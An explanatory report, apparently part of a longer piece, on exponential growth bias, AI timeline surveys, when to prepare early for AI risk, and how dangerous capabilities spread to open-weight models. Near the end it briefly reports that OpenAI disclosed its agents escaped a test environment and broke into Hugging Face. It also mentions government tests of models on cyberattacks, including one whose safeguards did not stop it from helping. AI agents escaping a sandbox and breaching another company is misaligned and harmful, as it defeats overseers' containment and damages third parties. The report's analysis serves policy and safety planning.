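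Falling series are much easier to extrapolate than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students 21 falling series, allowed 30 seconds for each and told them not to use formal mathematics. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers. Most of the fall in such a series has already happened in the part people see, and the series cannot go below zero.

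This matters for AI because the same trend can appear as a falling price or as rising performance per dollar. If the price of computing halves every year, after five years it is a thirty-second of what it was, and a dollar buys 32 times as much. Based on the fitted values, a typical participant would expect performance per dollar to only double, but the price to fall 10- to 14-fold.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a reminder that experienced researchers can underestimate exponential growth too. But other researchers have found the same bias in very different settings, so the evidence for it does not depend on that one study.

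In household finance, *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 5 percent interest, $10,000 grows to about $70,000 in that time. Someone who counts only the $500 of interest earned each year on the original $10,000 expects $30,000.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020 that had just passed. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. People became more willing to accept distancing once they had seen the correct growth.

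People also underestimate the benefit of slowing a trend. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated the number of cases under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and how many cases the slowdown would prevent. The third estimate should equal the difference between the first two, but for 66 to 76 percent of the participants analysed, depending on the wording, it was smaller.

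### What reduces the bias

Changing the chart helps people judge exponential growth more than adding data does. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. They underestimated less when the axis was logarithmic, when the points lay exactly on the curve, and when they knew more mathematics. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most on linear axes and late in the epidemic, and came close to the right value on some logarithmic charts.

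Seeing more data points does not help people extrapolate exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They underestimate the growth factor and then apply that underestimate consistently. A calculator helps with the arithmetic, but *Misperception of Exponential Growth* attributes part of the error to misunderstanding the process, which a calculator cannot fix. Participants in that experiment also greatly overestimated their own accuracy.

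*The exponential growth bias in graphs* found that logarithmic charts can also mislead people when they do not suit the question. Students of formal sciences did no better than humanities students at first, though they learned more from a short lesson. Their similar initial performance fits poorly with Ciccione's finding about mathematical knowledge, so it is unclear how much training protects people from these errors.

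### From students to forecasters

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students. All 227 participants in *Intuition and exponential growth*, for example, studied subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Professional AI forecasters use logarithmic charts and calculators, and the bias is smallest or easiest to correct when people have these tools.

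The experiments also define continuing the trend as the right answer. Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend". AI forecasters disagree about whether something will stop the trend, so a low forecast can come from bias or from a considered belief in a limit.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts who answer new questions about AI every month. When this survey opened in April 2026, METR's longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling every seven months, almost exactly METR's original rate. At the faster rate seen since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours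 and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Yet the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes 1.2 doublings, or one every two and a half to three years. The median forecasts therefore match the trend for eight months, then imply growth at about a quarter of its speed. Either exponential growth bias or a belief that the trend is about to slow would produce this pattern. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

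*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that members of the public with a good forecasting record in other studies expected the same amount of AI progress as those with a poor one. This is some evidence that expecting slow progress is not simply due to a lack of forecasting skill. The panel's experts expected faster progress than the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on the easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Both forecasts now look far too low, since GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the hardest tier in September 2026.

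### How the question changes the date

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, whose 2023 results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Its 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116.

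An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The 69-year gap must then come mostly from the wording. People who were asked about occupations began by giving dates for particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think about the hardest cases.

The surveys also varied the form of the answer. Some respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, while others gave its probability by a given year. Forecasts tend to be later when the year is given, because respondents can enter a low number. Those who must name a year for 50 percent have to start by supposing that the event will probably happen.

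The LEAP survey of 2025 shows another effect of wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid. Murphy and colleagues first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario, and the institute changed its wording after readers pointed out the mistake. If every respondent were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 25 percent even if nobody thought rapid progress likely.

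### Why the headline dates cannot be compared

| Source | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Same survey | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
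| Same panel, superforecasters | As above | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |

In the 2026 panel, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote to the same article instead sets the standard at top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

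The 2050 date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Multiplying that 80 percent by the conditional probabilities gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers. Panellists might also take several years to agree that AGI exists.

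Metaculus defines its systems by lists of tests. Its "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Its "weakly general" system must pass an easier set, which includes a video game. The model car requires robotics, which the 2026 panel's definition leaves out, but no Metaculus test requires a system to beat good professionals in every office job. The 18-year gap between October 2032 and 2050 is therefore a poor measure of how much the two groups disagree.

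Changes over time within one series of forecasts are more informative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates and recommends questioning the same panel repeatedly to separate real changes of mind from noise. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task moved 13 years earlier. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their estimates, but it considered none of the forecasts especially reliable. When forecasts keep moving in the same direction, forecasters probably gave too little weight to the trend at first, though a run of surprising results could have the same effect.

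### Ranges that are too narrow

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. For each question, he asked for a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that many of his readers were overconfident, even before the outcomes of their forecasts were known. If people are well calibrated, about 90 percent of their ranges should contain the true answer. On the programming question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. At least half will therefore miss, whatever happens in 2027. Since only about 10 percent should miss, at least 40 percent of the readers were overconfident. Carlini found the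 same pattern across the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who dismissed AI as a fad. His readers chose to take part, so the exact share may not apply to other groups.

Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 percent of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49 percent to each expert's own uncertainty. An expert who thought the others were equally well informed would have reason to give a wider range.

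### What insiders know

Staff at AI companies see models before the public does, and large buyers of chips learn delivery dates and specifications early. This gives them useful information. For example, including Anthropic's unreleased models slightly raised the estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up. But early access usually gives a lead of only months, which cannot by itself justify expecting AGI twenty years earlier unless the unreleased results change someone's view of the whole trend. A hardware roadmap is even more limited because it shows how much computing power will be available but not what models will do with it.

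If such knowledge made a large difference, industry experts should expect much faster progress than academics. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists among their 339 experts. This is evidence against a large effect, although the industry group probably includes many people who have never used an unreleased frontier model.

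Company leaders, by contrast, have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction more specific and explained why its author doubted it. Anthropic's forecast will soon provide a rare test of whether seeing the models first improves a company's forecasts.

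### Commercial interest and self-selection

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that overhyping is part of an AI chief executive's job, and that nobody relies on tobacco executives to say whether tobacco is safe. Predicting early dates for AGI helps a company attract investors and staff, which is a good reason to give its leaders' statements less weight, but it does not show that the leaders are wrong or insincere. The small difference between industry staff and academics suggests that commercial interest does not affect everyone in the industry equally.

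People who expect AI to matter are more likely to study it, publish predictions about it and answer surveys about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. *2025 in AI predictions* notes a similar effect among people who publish short-term forecasts.

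Survey results can vary considerably depending on which experts are asked. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56 percent of experts had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17 percent of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found 33 percent among practitioners and 10 percent among the public. However, these questions measure approval, and people who view AI unfavourably may still expect it to progress rapidly.

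Superforecasters provide a better check on self-selection because most of them earned their reputation by forecasting geopolitics. They have no special access to unreleased models and usually no stake in AI companies, yet in 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 20 percent, on a differently worded question. Their 2026 answers imply about 40 percent by 2047. So forecasters need not work in AI to expect AGI around mid-century, although superforecasters read the experts' arguments and may partly defer to them.

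Self-selection also doesn't show which group is right. People may enter the field because they were already enthusiastic about it, or because they noticed good evidence before others did.

### Why sceptics expect less

The most general sceptical argument is that every exponential trend in the physical world eventually bends. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling L can be written as

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

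where k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀ it is almost identical to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives 1 − y/L, so when the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling it is only 10 percent below the exponential. If it has been doubling every year, that is a delay of less than two months, which the noise in most AI data would hide. The sceptic and the extrapolator can therefore both fit the record well until shortly before the trend bends.

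The sceptic still needs a reason to put the ceiling in a particular place. In a discussion of *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, one participant said that predictions of when a particular trend will bend are usually far off. Another replied that a forecast with a bend is still arguably the better model, since the bend will come. A forecaster can accept both points by using a range of possible ceilings, which lowers the average long-range forecast but hardly changes the forecast for next year.

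Some sceptics doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough. In the NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, only 17 percent of language-processing researchers agreed that larger versions of existing techniques could in practice solve every important problem in the field. They knew the methods well, so lack of expertise does not explain their answer. But they gave it before most of the recent gains, and the methods themselves have improved since then, which makes it harder to say how well their answer has held up.

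Others doubt that investment will last. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, forecasters disagreed about whether the investment was a bubble or was supported by real revenue. A sceptic who expects spending to stop growing questions a premise of the standard argument, and more practice with exponential curves would not change that forecast.

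## Models of timing: when it pays to act early on a risk

Improving technology can be a reason to wait. A research group that needs several years of computing might finish sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine than by starting today. In the half-joking paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) calculated when waiting leads to an earlier finish. Preparing for a risk differs from running a computation in ways that usually favour an earlier start.

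### When waiting finishes a job sooner

Let L be the time a job would take on a machine bought today, D the doubling time of computing speed, and w the length of the wait. A machine bought after the wait is 2^(w/D) times as fast, so the total time from today is

T = w + L × 2^(−w/D)

A longer wait adds to the first term and takes away from the second. The rate at which T changes with w is

dT/dw = 1 − (L × ln 2 / D) × 2^(−w/D)

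At w = 0 this is negative only if L is greater than D / ln 2, so any shorter job should start at once. If speed doubles every 18 months, the threshold is 18 / 0.693, or 26 months. For a longer job, setting the expression to zero gives the best wait:

w = (D / ln 2) × ln(L × ln 2 / D)

A job that would take 41.2 months if started today should start 12 months from now. It then runs for 26 months and finishes in month 38, about three months sooner than if it had started today.

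*Simulations* (2012) gives the same formula and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A group that waits for a faster machine that never arrives loses the time it spent waiting.

Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to suggest that AI training runs might stop getting longer. A developer planning a run longer than a certain threshold would do better to start later. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, the threshold is 30 months. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed to a third each year, it falls to about eight months.

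### Why a risk is different

The research group decides when to start, and nothing bad happens if it finishes late. When people prepare for a risk, other people's actions determine when they must be ready, and half-finished preparation is usually better than none.

Suppose the 41.2-month job is a set of safety tests, and each completed test gives some protection. After 12 months, a team that started at once has done 29 percent of the work, while a team that waited those 12 months has done none. After 24 months the figures are 58 and 46 percent, and the second team catches up only in month 32. If the danger arrives before then, waiting leaves people less protected. The team that waited finishes the whole job three months sooner, but that is a small benefit compared with the added risk.

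Much preparation also gets no faster as computers improve. Suppose a four-year programme needs two years of consultation and legislation, then two years of computer-based research. Only the research would speed up, and its 24 months fall below the 26-month threshold, so waiting would delay the whole programme even though its full 48 months are well above the threshold. Ord calls this kind of constraint serial depth in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). For example, builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers there are. Ord was less sure of this consideration than of his others, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

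AI risk adds another complication, because the progress that makes preparation easier also brings the danger closer. A safety team that waits until AI can do most of its research may find that the same AI has already created the problem the team meant to prevent.

### Which work to do first

Ord's main argument for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

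Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing an organisation's direction helps more before it has spent years going the wrong way, and early training is useful for more of a person's career. Ord suggested that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money, skills and political influence, because people can redirect them as they learn more. He therefore recommended building up such resources first and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades.

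Ord based that advice on surveys whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. If the wait is about ten years, recruits have less time to train others, and a specific research project is more likely to address the systems that actually arrive.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do specific work early even if AI is unlikely to arrive soon. If it does arrive soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each extra person makes more difference. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. The value of one more unit of effort is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort before the solution is needed. If a problem will get ten times as much work in total, an extra year of work on it is worth a tenth as much.

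Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The relative value of work on the two cases is

value(soon) / value(later) = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort it will eventually receive. He collected estimates of how the two cases compare from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the median ratios for p, n and r were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

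His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent increase today leaves the total 1 percent higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, since one more unit is a larger percentage of a small total. With a median ratio of 3 for past work, the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours work on later arrival.

The estimates behind the medians varied widely. In the first model, the lowest estimates multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150. Both models favour work on early arrival once early arrival is more than a third as likely as later arrival, but that threshold depends on guesses, now more than ten years old, about the amount of past work.

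*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* questions how much extra weight to give scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early. It argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well, and that the future is likely to go better on longer timelines, partly because slower change would let institutions respond. A slightly smaller chance of preventing a takeover in a world that would otherwise go well might therefore be worth more than a larger chance in a world that handles its other problems badly.

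More elaborate models calculate how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who divides money between research and influence to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. But real funders have to guess what others will do, and urgent work may go unfunded if each expects the others to pay for it.

### A 20 percent chance of early arrival

Suppose a government thinks a dangerous AI capability has a 20 percent chance of arriving in five years and an 80 percent chance of arriving in 15. Preparation takes four years. It costs $10 million if the government starts early, but only $6 million if it waits until the danger is close, because it will then know better what to build. Being unprepared would cost $100 million. These figures are invented.

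A planner who uses only the median date, year 15, starts in year 11 and is unprepared if the capability arrives in year 5. The expected cost of this plan is 0.2 × $100 million + 0.8 × $6 million, or $24.8 million. A planner who uses the whole distribution and starts now pays $10 million and is ready in either case. Starting now is cheaper as long as being unprepared would cost more than $26 million.

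Nearsightedness could remove that advantage. Suppose the early work prevents only half the damage if the risk arrives early, and the government has to redo all of it if the risk arrives later. The expected cost of starting now is then 10 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 6 = $24.8 million, the same as waiting. So the case for starting early depends on how well people can prepare for something they have not yet seen, as well as on its probability.

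Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three to 100 years away. In an August interview, he told Robert Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also find it credible that it won't.

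The same reasoning supports slow projects. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time once they allow for transformative AI arriving early. He thinks governments and academics hedge too little against early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may be neglecting slow projects.

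### How dangerous capabilities spread

The examples so far treat arrival as a single date, but a capability reaches different people at different times. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Over time, a given performance therefore costs less to reach, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

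Together, these effects mean that a large developer reaches a new capability first, a medium-sized company gets there later, and eventually an individual can train a model that has it. By then the large developer has usually moved on to newer capabilities. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, if a capability first cost $100 million to train, a company with $1 million could train it after three and a half years, and a person with $1,000 could after nearly nine.

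The leader keeps its advantage only while better performance is useful. Once handwriting recognition passed 99 percent accuracy, smaller developers could catch up because there was little left to gain. But in a direct contest such as financial trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal.

For dangerous capabilities, this sequence gives governments some time, because at first they need to watch only a few large developers. Those developers can look for dangers and use their better models to build defences before the capability spreads and oversight gets harder. But in some fields attackers may have such a large advantage that a better model does not help defenders. A very capable model for predicting protein structures might still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

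Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that budgets are fixed, that developers have equal access to new methods, and that they use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending fastest and keep many algorithms secret, which widens their lead. But someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, pays none of the training cost, so access can spread much faster than falling training costs alone would suggest.

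### How long the window lasts

For someone using an existing model, the price of running it matters more than the cost of training. Suppose an attack first costs $1 million in model fees and becomes affordable to many more people at $1,000, a thousandfold fall. The length of the window is log 1,000 divided by the log of the annual factor:

| Annual fall in price | Time to a thousandfold fall | Result if four years of preparation start on day one |
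|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.7 years | Ready 1.3 years late |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | Ready 1 year late |
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | Ready 4 months early |
| 40 percent | 13.5 years | Ready 9.5 years early |

At the slowest rate, a government can wait until someone demonstrates the capability and still have years to spare. At the tenfold rate, it has to start a year before the capability exists, so it must act on a forecast. The window may also be shorter than a constant rate implies, because prices for new capabilities have tended to fall fastest at first.

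Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards. She thinks such controls can work for a year or two but will eventually fail, because each level of capability needs less hardware over time. Similarly, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

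Toner would use the buffer to make society harder to harm. Her examples include helping power and water companies improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

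Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability. Forecasters can lengthen it by showing convincingly that the capability is coming, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner values tests of whether models help novices make biological weapons partly for this reason. She concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and she does not expect the approach to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

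### How far open-weight models lag

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of the buffer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index; its earlier estimate was three months.

For cyberattacks the lag is somewhat longer but has been shrinking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short security tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude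 model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, which suggests that public tests understate it. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the lag would be seven or eight months rather than four.

All these estimates also leave out abilities that no open-weight model has matched, because a lag has an end date only once an open-weight model has caught up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, measures the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. The missing abilities may be the hardest to copy. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict when open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models showed in April 2026. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat the other open-weight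 models but was far behind the leading American models on the hardest attacks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

Even eight months is far too short for a four-year programme. Software companies can fix known weaknesses in that time, but work on new laws, laboratories and vaccine factories has to start before a closed model shows the dangerous ability.

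### The case for caution

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is as much a reason to avoid acting too early as too late, because a rule written for the wrong danger can also become hard to remove.

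Waiting for information can be quite valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. In the earlier example, the government can wait a year, because preparation takes four years and would still finish by year 5. If a year of study would show for certain which date is right, the government would spend $10 million in the 20 percent of cases where arrival is early and $6 million in the rest, for an expected cost of $6.8 million. That is $3.2 million less than starting at once, so the study is worth up to that amount. A second year of waiting would leave too little time to prepare for early arrival.

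Ord doubts that any study can settle when transformative AI will arrive, because he expects the uncertainty to last until it is almost here. If he is right, people who wait for the answer lose the chance to prepare for an early arrival and gain little. But a study that doesn't narrow down the date can still be worthwhile if it shows which defences would work.

False alarms can also do harm, because people may ignore a later warning that turns out to be right. If each warning gives a 20 percent chance of early arrival, about four in five will look mistaken afterwards. If an agency gives five independent warnings of this kind, there is about a one in three chance that none comes true (0.8⁵ = 0.33), even if every probability was correct. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI once 2027 has passed, because many took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. Cotton-Barratt thought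 that the fear of looking silly would also discourage people from working on early arrival.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. On this view, high test scores are a poor guide to when AI will affect the world, because companies still have to build products and learn to rely on them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Governments would therefore have time to respond to problems as they appear.

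Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs and the economy, because a criminal group needs no safety approval and does not have to retrain thousands of employees. It does face practical obstacles, such as getting laboratory equipment or turning a software flaw into a working attack, but these matter more for biological weapons than for hacking, which a few people with a computer could carry out.

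Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand and recover from harm (resilience) than restrict who may have powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related argument by comparing such restrictions with limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, which have taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is public.

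The sceptics and Toner agree on many measures even though they disagree about how fast AI is moving. Better computer security and disease monitoring would be useful whether dangerous AI arrived in five years, in 15 or not at all, so a government can justify them even if it thinks early arrival is fairly unlikely. A permanent ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would need much stronger evidence, because it would give up the benefits of open release every year and would be hard to enforce once many developers could build such models.

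## Observed decisions: who acted early, and on what expectation

Some organisations have acted on AI risk because of a forecast, some when a model crossed a measured threshold, and some only after something went wrong. Those that relied on a forecast acted earliest but had the weakest evidence.

### A bet on a 10 percent chance

In May 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT appeared, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was only fairly confident in this estimate, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance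 at 1 percent or more.

Trend extrapolation played little part in this estimate. Karnofsky looked at forecasts of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, which was Moravec's question, but thought they had very limited relevance to what AI would be able to do. The best survey he could find implied a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean), but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical discussions with three friends who were young researchers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Outsiders could not check those discussions, and Karnofsky conceded that the three were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and Steinhardt commissioned the 2021 benchmark forecasts that proved too low.

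In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that he would have funded the cause even if he had thought advanced AI very unlikely to arrive within 20 years, but would have given it lower priority. Twenty years counted as urgent because philanthropy often works by helping a field grow, which is slow. The date also affected what he thought worth funding. He had previously believed that technical safety work done in 2016 would be useless, because AI methods would change completely before the danger arrived. That objection was weaker if the danger might arrive within 20 years.

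He listed several ways the decision could be wrong. His advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber, AI companies might do the necessary safety work anyway, and publicity about the risks might bring premature regulation. To test his views, he asked 35 AI researchers, including likely critics, to talk with him, and he spoke with 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, though a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk.

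His 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and a single outcome cannot show whether 10 percent was the right probability. Later evidence gives more support to his decision to build a field before funding many specific projects. Ten years later the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reported that it was short of staff and that there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

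### The same funder, with shorter timelines

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, the organisation committed about as much as in all of 2025. The head of this work attributes the urgency partly to shorter timelines, and bases those timelines on progress in AI capabilities, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal use of the models. The organisation also shortened its approval process and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

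Shorter timelines also changed the kind of work the funder did. According to staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it closed an open call for applications and put more effort into recruiting people to fill gaps that applicants had missed. This takes more staff time per dollar spent, but the funder no longer has to wait for someone to propose the missing project.

Timelines explain only part of the increase. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. It is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare, which have little to do with AI timelines. It considers most of its AI work worthwhile even if transformative AI is a long way off. It also funds some of the evidence behind short timelines through Epoch AI, whose funding it recently renewed with $68 million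 over three years.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They asked for this because AI companies believe they may be close to automating their own research, which could make capabilities improve faster than people can understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

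The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said they wanted to be able to slow down later, not to pause now. This let people with different timelines sign the same statement. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI pointed to experts who thought an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) was plausible within two years, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

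An incident may have contributed as well. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter does not mention the breach, but it was fresh in everyone's mind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count of signatures made on the evening of publication:

| Company | Signatures | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
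|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

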